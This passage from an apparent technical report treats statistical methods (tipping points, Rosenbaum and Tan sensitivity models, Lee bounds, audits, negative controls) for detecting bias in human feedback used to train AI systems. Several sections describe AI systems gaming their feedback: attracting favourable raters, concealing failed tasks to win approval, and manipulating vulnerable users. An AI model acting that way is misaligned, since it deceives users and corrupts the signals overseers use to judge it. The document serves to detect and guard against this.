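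The range is usually too wide to show whether the update should favor the new response. At 24%, the optimal policy would divide the odds of the new response by about 100,000, and at 84% it would multiply them by about 16 million. Sparser feedback makes the range even wider. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) examined about 70,000 customer-support conversations, of which customers had rated only 5.55%, so worst-case bounds on approval would be more than 94 percentage points wide. The rated conversations were also slightly longer and somewhat more positive in tone than the unrated ones.

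### The tipping point

The company only needs to know whether the share exceeds half. The new response already has 240 supporters, so it needs 260 more among the 600 silent people to reach half. It loses its majority if fewer than 43.3% of them prefer it. At that threshold, the 1,000 people divide as follows.

| Preference | Left a label | Left no label | Share who left a label |
|---|---|---|---|
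| New response | 240 | 260 | 48% |
| Current response | 160 | 340 | 32% |

The odds of leaving a label are 240 to 260 for supporters of the new response and 160 to 340 for supporters of the current one, which gives an odds ratio of 1.96. If the true odds ratio is higher than that, most people prefer the current response and the update is a mistake.

The ratio of the two response rates is 48/32, or 1.5, which equals the recorded odds of 240 to 160 because the true odds are even at the tipping point and the difference in response rates accounts for the whole recorded lead. A low response rate therefore lowers the tipping point much less than it widens the worst-case bounds. With 60% of labels favouring the new response, the tipping odds ratio would be 1.54 if only 5.55% of people had left labels, and it can never fall below 1.5. A bigger majority gives more protection. With 80% of labels in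 favour, supporters of the new response would have to be four times as likely to respond as its opponents.

A ratio of 1.5 is small. The ratios of 2.5 and more than nine in Morandi and Viswanathan's work are for thumbs ratings of single answers. They don't carry over directly to comparisons, but they make 1.5 hard to dismiss. Sampling error weakens the result further. The 95% interval for the labelled share runs from about 55% to 65%, and at its lower end the tipping odds ratio drops to about 1.4.

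Some conclusions could be overturned only by a much stronger hidden bias. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied a year later that, to explain the link, the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers (recounted in Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017, *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*). Such a large difference seemed unlikely, so the calculation strengthened the case against smoking.

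### Adding label distortion

The calculation so far assumes that every label is well informed. If the new response misled one in six of the 240 people who voted for it, those 40 votes belong on the other side. The labelled people then split 200 to 200, so the majority disappears even before accounting for the people who gave no label.

Smaller amounts of distortion lower the amount of hidden selection that would overturn the update.

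| Votes the system induced | Labelled people whose target judgement favours the new response | Support needed among the 600 silent people | Tipping odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 43.3% | 1.96 |
| 10 | 230 | 45.0% | 1.65 |
| 20 | 220 | 46.7% | 1.40 |
| 30 | 210 | 48.3% | 1.18 |
| 40 | 200 | 50.0% | 1.00 |

A trainer who considers selection and distortion separately could find each tolerable and still be wrong about the update. If the system induced 20 votes, an odds ratio of 1.4 is enough to reverse the decision.

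Error rates give another way to set limits on distortion. Let s be the share of labelled people whose target judgement favours the new response, a the share of those people who vote for it, and b the share of the others who vote for it anyway. Then

recorded share = a × s + b × (1 − s), so s = (recorded share − b) / (a − b).

If a is 100% and b is 20%, a recorded share of 60% corresponds to a true share of 50%. If checks against well-informed judgements instead put b between 5% and 15%, the true share among labelled people is between 53% and 58%. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) builds similar bounds for labels supplied by language models. It requires outside validation to set the limits on error rates, because models that share training data can make the same mistakes, so their agreement can be poor evidence of accuracy.

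Wen and colleagues' experiments produced largely unearned gains in approval of 6 to 14 points, and ten would be enough here.

### Rosenbaum's and Tan's models

Real logs contain other information about each comparison, such as its topic, and trainers need a way to express how much selection might remain after they account for it. Two models from causal inference do this using odds. Here odds(p) means p / (1 − p), x is the recorded data, and e(x) is the propensity, which in this setting is the probability of a label given x.

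Paul Rosenbaum's model compares two people who look identical in the log but differ in some hidden trait, with values u and u′. It assumes that

odds(e(x, u)) / odds(e(x, u′)) ≤ Γ for every pair of values.

Zhiqiang Tan's marginal sensitivity model compares people who hold a given preference y with everyone who looks the same in the log:

1/Λ ≤ odds(e(x, y)) / odds(e(x)) ≤ Λ.

Zhao and colleagues describe Tan's model as a natural modification of Rosenbaum's, which analysts mostly use in studies that match similar people. When Λ is 1, labels are missing at random. As Λ grows without limit, the model's restriction on hidden selection disappears.

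At the tipping point in the example, supporters of the new response leave labels 48% of the time, supporters of the current one 32%, and people overall 40%. The odds of leaving a label are 1.38 times the overall odds for supporters of the new response, and the overall odds are 1.42 times the odds for supporters of the current one. For the majority to disappear, Λ must therefore be at least 1.42 in Tan's model. Rosenbaum's model compares the two sides directly, so Γ must be at least 1.96, the product of the two ratios. An analyst who reports that a result "survives hidden selection of 1.5" has to say which model that refers to, because the majority in this example would survive 1.5 in Rosenbaum's model but not in Tan's.

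Rosenbaum's limit covers any hidden trait, such as impatience or loneliness, as well as the preference itself. Each side's response rate is an average over people with different values of the trait, so the two sides' odds of responding can't differ by more than a factor of Γ. A trait with a Γ below 1.96 therefore can't overturn the majority.

Tan's model also gives a range for any chosen Λ. If labels were missing at random, each one would stand for itself and 1.5 silent people, since there are 600 silent people and 400 labels. The model allows the 1.5 to be multiplied by anything from 1/Λ to Λ. The lowest share comes from shrinking the weight of favourable labels and inflating the weight of the others:

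lowest share = 240(1 + 1.5/Λ) / [240(1 + 1.5/Λ) + 160(1 + 1.5Λ)].

Swapping 1.5/Λ and 1.5Λ gives the highest share. Zhao and colleagues' method reduces to this formula when the log contains no other information. To allow for sampling error, Zhao and colleagues resample the data many times and calculate the lowest and highest share each time. Their 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of the lowest shares to the 97.5th percentile of the highest. The table does not account for sampling error.

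| Λ | Range from the formula | Range if the weights must add up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.2 | 55–65% | 55–64% |
| 1.5 | 48–71% | 48–68% |
| 2 | 40–77% | 42–72% |
| 3 | 29–85% | 36–76% |

When Λ is 3, the formula's upper bound is 84.6%, which is impossible for these people because the worst-case limit is 84%. The bound is too high because the weights imply 1,560 comparisons instead of 1,000. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (Ishikawa, He and Kanamori, 2024) explains that older methods relaxed such constraints to make the calculation easier, which made their bounds too pessimistic. The last column shows the results when the weights are required to match the actual 1,000 comparisons. This constraint makes little difference near the tipping point, which is a Λ of 1.40 with the formula and 1.42 with the constraint.

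### Judging what is plausible

The tipping point is useful only to someone who has an idea of how strong hidden selection might be. A common way to get one is to measure how strongly a recorded variable affects selection, then check whether an equally strong hidden variable would overturn the preference update.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) describes using this benchmarking at the travel company Booking.com, in a study of whether buying an extra, such as a taxi transfer, leads customers to book more accommodation later. Loyal customers might do both anyway, and the data only partly captured loyalty. The method has separate parameters for how well the hidden trait predicts the outcome and how well it predicts who buys the extra. The real results are confidential, so the published figures come from a simulation, in which the extra appeared to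 lead to 0.123 more bookings per customer. A hidden trait as strong as the recorded membership variables could have reduced this to 0.084, or to 0.071 after allowing for sampling error.

The true effect in the simulation was 0.070, so the adjusted interval narrowly excluded it. In the company's actual analysis, a benchmark based on all its loyalty measures together pushed the lower bound below zero. The team still concluded that the effect was positive, because it judged that scenario implausibly strong.

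Benchmarking only a trait's effect on selection can mislead in the other direction, by making the update look too fragile. Suppose that half of the 1,000 comparisons are about code, where 50% of people leave labels, and half are about personal matters, where 30% do. The odds ratio between topics is 2.33, well above the tipping point of 1.96. Now suppose a hidden trait divides people into two equal groups with those same response rates and explains all the hidden selection. The majority disappears only if at least 90% of the first group and at most 10% of the second prefer the new response, and few traits divide opinion that sharply. A trainer should therefore benchmark the trait's relationship to both selection and preference, and treat a single odds ratio as a cautious limit that assumes the trait and the preference nearly coincide.

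### Using an AI judge on the silent cases

An AI judge can read all 1,000 comparisons, including the 600 without labels. Chen and colleagues use the judge's verdicts without assuming they are accurate. Their method requires only that, among people with the same true rating and the same recorded traits, the verdict is unrelated to whether the person responded. They call a verdict that meets this condition a weak shadow variable.

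Suppose the judge picks the new response in 80% of the comparisons where the person voted for it and in 30% of those where the person voted against it. Among the silent cases it picks the new response half the time. If its error rates are the same there, the share s of silent people who prefer the new response satisfies

0.8s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.5,

so s is 40%. The overall share is then 48%, and the new response has lost its majority. If the judge wrongly picked the new response in 25% of the silent cases instead of 30%, s would be about 45% and the overall share 51%. A five-point difference that the trainer can't observe would change the decision.

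With a five-point rating scale and a yes-or-no verdict, the equations no longer have a single solution, so the method gives a range. Chen and colleagues tested it on 3,300 dialogues between customers and the automated service of the Chinese retailer JD.com. Adding the AI verdicts narrowed the range for the mean rating from an average width of 2.05 points to 0.23. The ratings came from independent annotators, and language models simulating customers determined which ratings were hidden. In this test, among dialogues with the same true rating, the verdict was only weakly related to whether the rating was hidden.

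A system that shapes its own feedback could easily strengthen the link between the judge's verdict and whether people respond. If a warm closing line makes the verdict more favorable and also prompts pleased readers to click, the verdict will predict who responds even among equally satisfied people. Chen and colleagues allow for this with a parameter that lets the odds of non-response differ between verdicts by a chosen factor. They also advise asking the judge factual questions, such as whether the service resolved the problem, instead of asking it to imitate the customer.

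### When an update changes how many people respond

Companies often test an update by giving it to a random group of users and not to others. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable, but the people who choose to respond in each group may not be.

Suppose 10,000 users get the current version and 10,000 get the new one. The current version receives 800 responses with 60% approval, and the new one receives 1,000 with 68%. The apparent gain is 8 points, but the extra 200 respondents might all be people who responded only because the new version pleased them. In 2009, the economist David Lee proposed handling this by estimating the effect on people who would respond to either version. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) explains and extends his method.

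The method assumes monotonicity, which here means that the new version never stops anyone from responding who would have responded to the current one. All 800 respondents to the current version would then have responded to either. In the new group, such people make up 800/1,000, or 80%, of respondents, but the trainer can't tell which 80%. So the trainer removes 200 people from the new group in the two most extreme ways:

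- If all 200 approved, 480 of the remaining 800 approve. That is 60%, so the effect is zero.
- If all 200 disapproved, 680 of the remaining 800 approve. That is 85%, so the effect is 25 points.

The effect is between 0 and 25 points, but this range applies to only about 8% of users, because the method does not estimate the effect for those who would have stayed silent.

Monotonicity can also hold in the other direction. The apologetic chatbot from an earlier section deterred some people from responding and encouraged none. It received 200 responses with 70% approval, while the original received 440 with 32% approval. Trimming the original's responses to 200 gives an effect of between 0 and 70 percentage points. The true effect was zero, so the developers could at least have seen from these bounds that the improvement might not be real.

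The trimming method fails when a system encourages some people to respond and deters others. Suppose the current version again has 800 respondents and 60% approval. The new version adds a friendly farewell, which prompts 200 more pleased readers to respond, and a quick apology, which stops 200 annoyed readers from complaining. Nobody's opinion changes. The new version still has 800 respondents, but now 680 of them, or 85%, approve. Because the numbers of respondents match, the method trims nothing and reports a gain of exactly 25 points, although the true effect is zero.

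Dropping the assumption greatly widens the range of possible effects. In the test with 800 and 1,000 responses, if the trainer allows that the new version may have stopped 200 people from responding and led 400 others to respond, the effect could be anywhere from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 53.

Semenova found that monotonicity failed in one of the standard applications, a study of how the US training programme JobCorps affected wages, which exist only for people with jobs. The extension lets the direction of the effect on employment vary between people, as long as their recorded characteristics determine it. It put the wage gain after 90 weeks at 4.0–4.6%, slightly below the 4.9% from Lee's own approach. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) cautions that even this assumption may be too strong, since everyone with the same characteristics must still respond in the same direction.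 For a chatbot, whether a message encourages or deters someone from giving feedback may depend on how satisfied they are, which is missing from the log.

### Many hidden decisions in a row

A chatbot can make a choice at every turn of a conversation, and each choice may depend on something missing from the log. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) shows how quickly the resulting errors build up in off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected by one policy to estimate how well another would do.

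Their smallest example is easy to adapt to feedback. Half of a chatbot's users are in a good mood and will approve at the end whatever the chatbot does, while the other half will disapprove regardless. At each turn the chatbot writes in a warm or neutral tone, choosing warm with probability √Γ / (1 + √Γ) for users in a good mood and 1 / (1 + √Γ) for the others. The log doesn't record mood. Among conversations that were warm for all T turns, the odds of approval are Γ^(T/2).

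With Γ = 1.96, the chatbot is warm in 58% of turns with cheerful users and 42% of turns with other users. An analyst who ignored mood would get the estimates below, however much data they had.

| Turns | Estimated approval if the tone were always warm | Estimated approval if it were always neutral | True approval in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 10 | 97% | 3% | 50% |

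Valid bounds for ten turns would have to extend from 97% down to 50% or lower. Off-policy evaluation multiplies one weight for each decision. If hidden information can make each weight wrong by some factor, those factors multiply too, so the possible error grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

Useful bounds are possible if only one decision depends on hidden information. Namkoong and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor's first decision about antibiotics may depend on unrecorded conditions, while later treatment follows a protocol based on recorded measurements, so only one weight is in doubt. A crude lower bound divides every good outcome by Γ and multiplies every bad one by Γ. Their tighter bound also requires the hidden adjustments to average to one, much as the weights in the earlier example had to add up to 1,000.

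They compared the tighter and crude bounds on simulated patients, for whom giving antibiotics at the start was better than withholding them. The first decision depended on hidden information with a true Γ of 5. The crude bounds ranked the two policies correctly only up to a Γ of 1.75, while the tighter bounds did so up to 5.6, so only the tighter bounds could have justified the right choice at the true value.

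A developer could try to create the same conditions by letting a component that sees only the log make every choice but one, which would keep the other choices sequentially ignorable. A chatbot that reacts to unlogged cues at every turn doesn't meet these conditions. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, obtain bounds for processes that never end, but they have to assume that past actions don't influence the hidden factors. Otherwise, they warn, an analyst may need to be "exponentially conservative". A user's background might satisfy that assumption, but their mood would not, because the chatbot's earlier replies would affect it.

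### Why a limit based on past behaviour may fail

All of these methods require someone to choose a limit on the strength of hidden selection. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) bases that choice on policymakers' prior beliefs. Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting experts, such as the doctors who made the original decisions. Those doctors gained nothing by exceeding the limit, but training rewards an AI system for whatever raises recorded approval, including hidden selection beyond the limit.

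Even when the candidates are fixed, choosing by recorded preference can favor those with the most hidden selection. Imagine 100 candidate responses, none better or worse than the current one. For 95 of them, people who prefer the candidate are at most 1.3 times as likely to leave a label as people who don't. For the other five, the ratio is 1.5. A trainer who had measured these ratios might set the limit at 1.3, since that covers 95% of cases. But at a ratio of 1.3, at most 57% of recorded labels favor the candidate, while at 1.5, 60% do. If the company adopts every candidate that reaches 60%, it adopts exactly the five that exceed the limit. Training makes the problem worse by producing new candidates that resemble those five.

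Training on worst-case values doesn't necessarily remove the incentive. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, choose the policy that does best under the most damaging hidden confounding that Tan's model allows. Suppose a trainer applies the same idea to log-odds rewards, and assumes that the recorded odds for any response may be too high by a factor of up to K. The worst-case reward is then

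log(recorded odds) − log K.

Subtracting the same amount from every response's score leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so attracting more favourable respondents still raises the score by as much as it did before.

The best reply is that a trainer shouldn't rely on a lasting limit. The tipping point of 1.96 is calculated from the current data and doesn't depend on assumptions about the system's habits. Before accepting the update, the trainer can follow up a random sample of the people who gave no feedback, measure selection on the new version, and compare it with the tipping point. Hess and colleagues also extend their method to improvement over an existing policy. The allowance does make a difference here, because the company keeps the current response unless the new one is ahead even in the worst case. With K = 1.3, the recorded odds of 1.5 shrink to 1.15, and the update multiplies the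 odds of the new response by about 4 instead of 58. If the follow-up shows that K could be 1.5 or more, the company makes no change.

Worst-case bounds can account for sampled people who don't reply, whatever they prefer. Suppose 90% of the sampled people reply and 60% of those prefer the new response. Ignoring sampling error, between 54% and 64% of the whole population prefers it, so it has a majority however the nonrespondents would have answered. This conclusion doesn't assume any limit on hidden selection, so training can't invalidate it by making that selection stronger.

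This reply seems adequate for selection, provided the system can't influence the follow-up. It helps much less with label distortion, because people misled by the new response will usually still be misled when asked again.

### Use on feedback that an AI system has influenced

No published study appears to have applied these bounds to feedback that an AI system had itself influenced. Chen and colleagues come closest, since their dialogues were with automated customer service, but the annotators weren't the customers, the non-response was simulated, and nobody trained the service on the results. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar introduced known amounts of confounding into their preference data. Morandi and Viswanathan's simulations with different response ratios loosely resemble a sensitivity analysis, but their simulated users didn't react to attempts to influence them.

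The simplest of these calculations, finding the tipping point, would be easy to do for a deployed system. It requires only the number of comparisons shown, the number of labels received and the number of those labels that favour the new response. A company could report the tipping point with every update without releasing any conversations.

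## Tests and audits that can reveal influence on feedback

A tipping point is the amount of hidden selection that would reverse a decision. A company can't use it to tell whether any hidden selection has occurred. For that, it needs information from outside the log or randomisation that the system can't undo.

### Why every log has two explanations

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that recorded data alone can't show whether labels are missing at random. Suppose a statistician fits a model in which people's decisions to respond depend on the missing labels. The model describes how often each pattern of recorded and missing labels occurs, how the recorded labels are distributed within each pattern, and what the missing labels would have been. The data can't contradict the last part, so the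 statistician can replace it with what missingness at random would imply, and the new model will fit exactly as well.

In the example with 1,000 comparisons, the recorded votes fit a 60% majority with equal response rates exactly as well as they fit an even split with unequal response rates. A test can appear to reject the hypothesis that data are missing at random only if it assumes a particular form for the alternative.

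Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a survey that the Slovenian government ran before a plebiscite on independence. It asked 2,074 people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote, and many answered "don't know". Under nine models of the missing answers, estimates of the share who would turn out and vote yes ranged from 74% to 89%. Four of the nine matched the recorded answers perfectly, and the missing-at-random counterparts of those four all gave 89.2%. In the plebiscite four weeks later, the share was 88.5%.

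Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for using missing at random as the main analysis. That seems reasonable for a survey of this kind, but its questionnaire had not been trained to attract favourable answers, as an AI system may be. Only the plebiscite, which was outside the survey data, showed which models were close.

Data can disprove a stricter version of the condition but can never prove it. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) explains that such a test is possible when at least two variables have missing values. Suppose a chatbot offers thumbs buttons and an optional survey. Under the stricter version, within each recorded topic, people who skip the survey should give the same share of thumbs-up as people who complete it. If the shares are 60% and 80%, the stricter version is false. Rubin's condition could still hold, because it allows skipping the survey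 to depend on a recorded thumbs rating.

### A biased estimate that looked robust

A sensitivity analysis measures how fragile a conclusion is, but a badly biased estimate can also be very hard to overturn. Young and Dillon (2026) were able to check this in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random subset of devices in an experiment. Other users could switch it on themselves, and about 4.5% of a comparable sample of 445,286 devices had done so. Young and Dillon estimated the feature's effects from these volunteers, adjusting for how people used their devices and what hardware they had, and compared the results with the experiment.

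They looked at a general measure of device performance and at the specific outcome that the feature was meant to change.

| | General measure | Targeted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from volunteers | Matched the experiment | A fall of 54 percentage points |
| Result of the experiment | A very small increase | A fall of 43 percentage points |
| Unexplained variation that a hidden trait would have to account for, in both adoption and outcome, to reduce the estimate to zero | 1.3% | 74.8% |

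The sensitivity analysis made the correct estimate look less reliable than the biased one because the correct estimate was much smaller. The feature barely changed the general measure, so a weak hidden trait could have produced that whole effect. The feature's effect on the targeted outcome was too large for any plausible hidden trait to produce all of it, but such a trait could still account for 11 points.

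An AI system that strongly inflates its own approval would look robust for the same reason. A trainer should therefore test an estimate against the threshold that matters for the decision, as the tipping-point calculation does, rather than against zero by default. If Microsoft had required the feature to cut the targeted outcome by at least 50 points, the volunteers' data would have led to the wrong decision.

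Young and Dillon also suggest checking how well the recorded data predict the outcome. Among volunteers, their best model predicted the targeted outcome barely better than guessing, a sign that something important was missing. Even for the general measure, they recovered the right answer only with care. They dropped the 32% of devices with too little overlap between adopters and others, and their worst-fitting models did no better than a raw comparison. A company that lets users opt in to a new chatbot could likewise use the same log and methods to estimate the chatbot's effect on usage correctly and its effect on satisfaction badly.

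### Re-judging a random sample

The most direct check is to draw conversations at random and give them to informed evaluators who have no connection with the system. An audit of 400 conversations estimates a share near 50% with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, whether the company has ten thousand conversations or a billion. That is easily precise enough to detect the gap for the assistant that received 88% approval while completing 60% of its tasks.

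An audit can also separate selection from distortion by using two samples. Suppose 80% of recorded ratings are favourable. Evaluators examine 400 rated conversations and find that 65% deserved approval, then examine 400 drawn from all conversations and find that 55% did. Distortion among the people who left ratings accounts for 15 points of the error, and selection accounts for the other 10 (with a standard error of about 3.4 points). This split differs slightly from the one given at the start, which used the labels that silent users would have left, because evaluators can judge a silent user's conversation but can't know how that user would have rated it.

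A company can learn how silent users would have clicked only by asking them, and their answers allow a test that the log alone can't support. Noonan, Adediran and colleagues (2022), in *An integrated approach to test for missing not at random*, combine the original labels with labels recovered later, then fit a model that uses the label and the other recorded data to predict whether the label was originally missing. If labels are missing at random, the coefficient on the label is zero. They prove that with a logistic model, recovering only some of the missing labels changes the model's constant but not that coefficient.

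In the example with 1,000 comparisons, suppose the company contacts 100 of the 600 silent people at random and 43 prefer the new response. The odds of preferring the new response are 1.5 among people who left labels and 0.75 among the silent people, a difference of about three standard errors. If the true share among silent people were 53%, a follow-up of 100 would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Noonan and colleagues show how to get more power from a small follow-up by concentrating it on the most informative kinds of cases and sampling at random within them.

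*Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022), which concerns health records, points out that following people up still requires assumptions about who gets a follow-up and who answers it. Researchers control much more of this process than of the original records, but people's willingness to engage may still depend on the outcome.

Evaluators also make mistakes that a larger sample won't remove. If the assistant succeeds on 60% of tasks and evaluators miss a fifth of its failures, they will report 68% success. A second, much more thorough check on a few dozen of the same tasks would give a rough estimate of this error.

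### Influence on a small minority

An average is a poor way to detect influence on a few people. Suppose a new version raises approval by 70 percentage points among 2% of users, as a chatbot that targets vulnerable users could, and leaves it unchanged among the rest. Average approval rises by 1.4 points. The table gives the number of users needed in each arm of a randomised comparison for an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% significance level, assuming that about half of users approve and every user gives a rating.

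| Share of users influenced | Rise in average approval | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 points | 200 |
| 10% | 7 points | 800 |
| 5% | 3.5 points | 3,200 |
| 2% | 1.4 points | 20,000 |
| 1% | 0.7 points | 80,000 |

When a new version of an AI system gets more positive feedback from only some users, halving the share of users affected quadruples the number of users a comparison needs to detect the rise. Even a large enough comparison can't show whether the new version served those users better or manipulated them.

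Evaluators who look for the behaviour itself need far fewer cases. If 2% of conversations contain manipulation, a random sample of 400 will contain about eight such conversations, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 3,000. But if evaluators recognise manipulation only a fifth of the time, they have a 20% chance of finding none. Even if evaluators who recognised every case found none in 400 conversations, the company could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.75%. In a product with a hundred million conversations, that could still mean up to about 750,000 containing manipulation.

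Breaking the results down by type of user requires even fewer people, provided the log records the right type. A difference of 70 points within one group is obvious after a few dozen people. But a chatbot can use cues in a conversation that nobody has turned into a category, so a company that checks only age, country and subscription type may find nothing.

### Randomising the questions and the request

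A company can put some questions to randomly chosen users and compare their answers with those of users the system chose. When the system mostly asked newcomers, 75% of votes favoured the agreeable answer, although 55% of all users preferred it. About 50 votes from randomly chosen users would usually be enough to reveal a gap that wide. The comparison has to be between cases with the same recorded data, because a system that selects using only logged data can produce lopsided but harmless samples. A gap that remains within each recorded category is evidence that the selection depended on something unrecorded. This test cannot detect distortion, since a misleading answer misleads randomly chosen users too.

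Testing for bias from non-response needs a different experiment, in which the company randomly varies how hard it tries to get an answer. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment of this kind, in a survey about work during Norway's first COVID-19 lockdown. Statistics Norway invited 10,000 randomly chosen adults and randomly varied their chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Participation was 45.7% without an incentive and about 51.7% with the largest incentives. If non-response did not bias the results, the groups should have given the same answers on average. Their answers differed, even after adjusting for recorded characteristics.

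Statistics Norway also had administrative records for everyone it invited, even those who never replied. These records confirmed the bias and showed that it grew as participation rose, because the money attracted people who were even less like the non-participants. Reminder emails had the opposite effect on who took part. Dutz and colleagues think that some people saw the invitation and declined, while others never noticed it, and that the two groups had different experiences of the lockdown. Paying users to rate a chatbot could likewise make a company's estimate less accurate, even if it brought in more ratings.

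The test also misses bias when a more prominent request multiplies the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users by the same factor. In the earlier chatbot example, 70% of users are satisfied, but recorded approval is 32% because only 2% of satisfied users respond, compared with 10% of dissatisfied ones. If a more prominent request raised these rates to 20% and 40%, recorded approval would rise to 54%, and the 22-point difference would reveal the bias. But if the request raised both rates fivefold, to 10% and 50%, recorded approval would still be 32%, and the test would not detect that this estimate is 38 points too low.

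The test has little power when participation changes only slightly. With participation rates like Norway's, the extra respondents make up about 12% of the high-incentive group. If their approval differed from everyone else's by 20 points, the group averages would differ by only 2.3 points, and detecting that difference would take about 7,300 respondents in each group. Some changes to the request hardly affect participation. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) describes a voter turnout survey that randomised an advance postcard, the question order, the title length and the visibility of a cash incentive. These changes together had no detectable effect on who replied (p = 0.418), so the researchers couldn't use them to correct for non-response.

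### Response rates across versions

Comparing response rates requires no extra experiment when a company already assigns users to versions at random. The original chatbot received 440 ratings from 10,000 users and the apologetic version received 200. That gap is far too large to be chance, but on its own it doesn't show whether fewer people were annoyed or annoyed people had stopped responding.

If an earlier follow-up has measured the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, the company can go further. Dividing each count by the matching rate should recover the total number of users:

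thumbs-up / p₊ + thumbs-down / p₋ = number of users.

For the original version, 140/0.02 + 300/0.10 = 10,000, which is the correct number of users. For the apologetic version, 140/0.02 + 60/0.10 = 7,600. That is 2,400 users too few, or about four standard errors if the old rates are exactly right. At least one of the rates must have changed, so the company shouldn't interpret the new approval figure until it does another follow-up.

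Some changes in response rates pass this check. If the new version changed the response rates to 2.2% and 7.67%, it would receive 154 thumbs-up and 230 thumbs-down, and the sum would again be 10,000. The company would conclude that satisfaction had risen from 70% to 77% when it was still 70%. A real improvement to 77% with unchanged response rates would produce the same log.

### Outcomes that quality can't affect

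Medical researchers often check a comparison by repeating it with an outcome the treatment can't have changed, which *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (2020) calls a negative control outcome. If a flu vaccine appears to prevent broken legs, the vaccinated people were probably different from the unvaccinated to begin with. An apparent effect is strong evidence of bias, but finding no effect doesn't rule bias out.

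For a chatbot, the control could be a fixed answer, written by a person, that users of both the old and new versions are asked to rate alongside the chatbot's own. Suppose 1,000 people in each group respond, and 55% approve of the fixed answer in the group with the old version and 63% in the group with the new one. The text is identical and the gap is more than three and a half standard errors, so either different kinds of people are responding or the new version has changed how people rate things.

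But a better chatbot might put people in a good mood, and they might then rate the fixed answer higher too, so it would no longer work as a negative control. The company can avoid this by collecting the rating before users see either version, then comparing those early ratings between the people who later gave feedback on each version. A difference shows that the versions attract feedback from different sorts of people. This form of the test misses selection that depends on how someone reacts to the chatbot's answer, which is probably the more common kind.

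Tasks that can't succeed are a useful control for distortion. A company could give paid testers a booking tool that always fails, and compare their approval of two assistants. Neither assistant can complete the booking, so a large difference in approval must come from how they handle the failure. If one admits the failure and gets 20% approval, while the other conceals it and gets 85%, as before, 50 testers per assistant are plenty to detect the difference. Someone still has to read the conversations, because an assistant might deserve higher approval for suggesting a good alternative.

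A single control can mislead by chance or because it was badly chosen, so researchers use many. *Evaluating the impact of instrumental variables in propensity score models* (2024) used 49 in a comparison of the blood thinners dabigatran and warfarin, and measured the remaining bias by the spread of the controls' estimated effects around zero. If ratings of 20 fixed answers rose by 3 to 5 points under a new chatbot, a 4-point rise in the chatbot's own ratings would not be evidence of improvement. This reasoning assumes that the controls have the same sort of bias as the outcome of interest. *A systematic approach to improving the reliability and scale of evidence* (2018), which uses the method on health records, acknowledges that nobody knows for certain that this assumption holds.

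Young and Dillon's placebo check shows that a test can easily miss the relevant bias. They compared devices without the feature in the experiment with devices without it in the volunteer sample, and detected no difference in either outcome. The estimate for the targeted outcome was still 11 points off, probably because the bias came from people who had switched the feature on, whom the check excluded.

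### Early ratings against later outcomes

A company can check whether some answers were right, for example by seeing whether a booking exists or whether a programmer kept the suggested code. Suppose it picks 200 rated tasks at random and checks a week later whether they succeeded. If the assistant completes 60% of its tasks, about 80 of the 200 will have failed. An honest assistant will have received early approval on about 20% of those failures, while an assistant that conceals failures will have received it on about 85%. The standard error is 4 or 5 points in each case, so 200 checks are enough to detect concealment on this scale.

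The company has to look up later outcomes itself because users won't report failures they never discovered. The system may still influence those outcomes. For example, users may return to a chatbot every day because it is useful or because they have come to depend on it.

An outcome also becomes less useful as a check once the company trains on it. The thumbs ratings in OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o had this weakness. A company that starts rewarding its assistant for code that programmers keep needs other evidence that the code is good.

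### Correcting labels with an audited subset

An audit can improve training as well as reveal a problem. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for a trainer with many cheap labels from an AI judge and a few reliable ones from people. The method calculates the training loss from the AI labels, uses the examples with both kinds of label to estimate how much the AI labels distort that loss, and subtracts the estimated distortion.

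The same idea works for a simple average. Suppose an AI judge approves of 70% of 10,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 400, it approves of 71% and people approve of 62%. The judge's approval rate is 9 points too high on the sample, so the corrected figure is 61%. If the judge and the people disagree on 15% of the 400, the standard error is about 1.9 points, compared with 2.4 from the human labels alone.

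Xia and colleagues tested the method on preference datasets. They reversed a random 40% of the labels to imitate a bad judge, then restored the true labels for 20% of the examples. In a more realistic version, a small language model supplied the cheap labels and a much larger one stood in for human labelers. The table shows how often the trained models beat a reference model or answer.

| Task | All labels treated alike | Corrected with the audited subset | All labels true |
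|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

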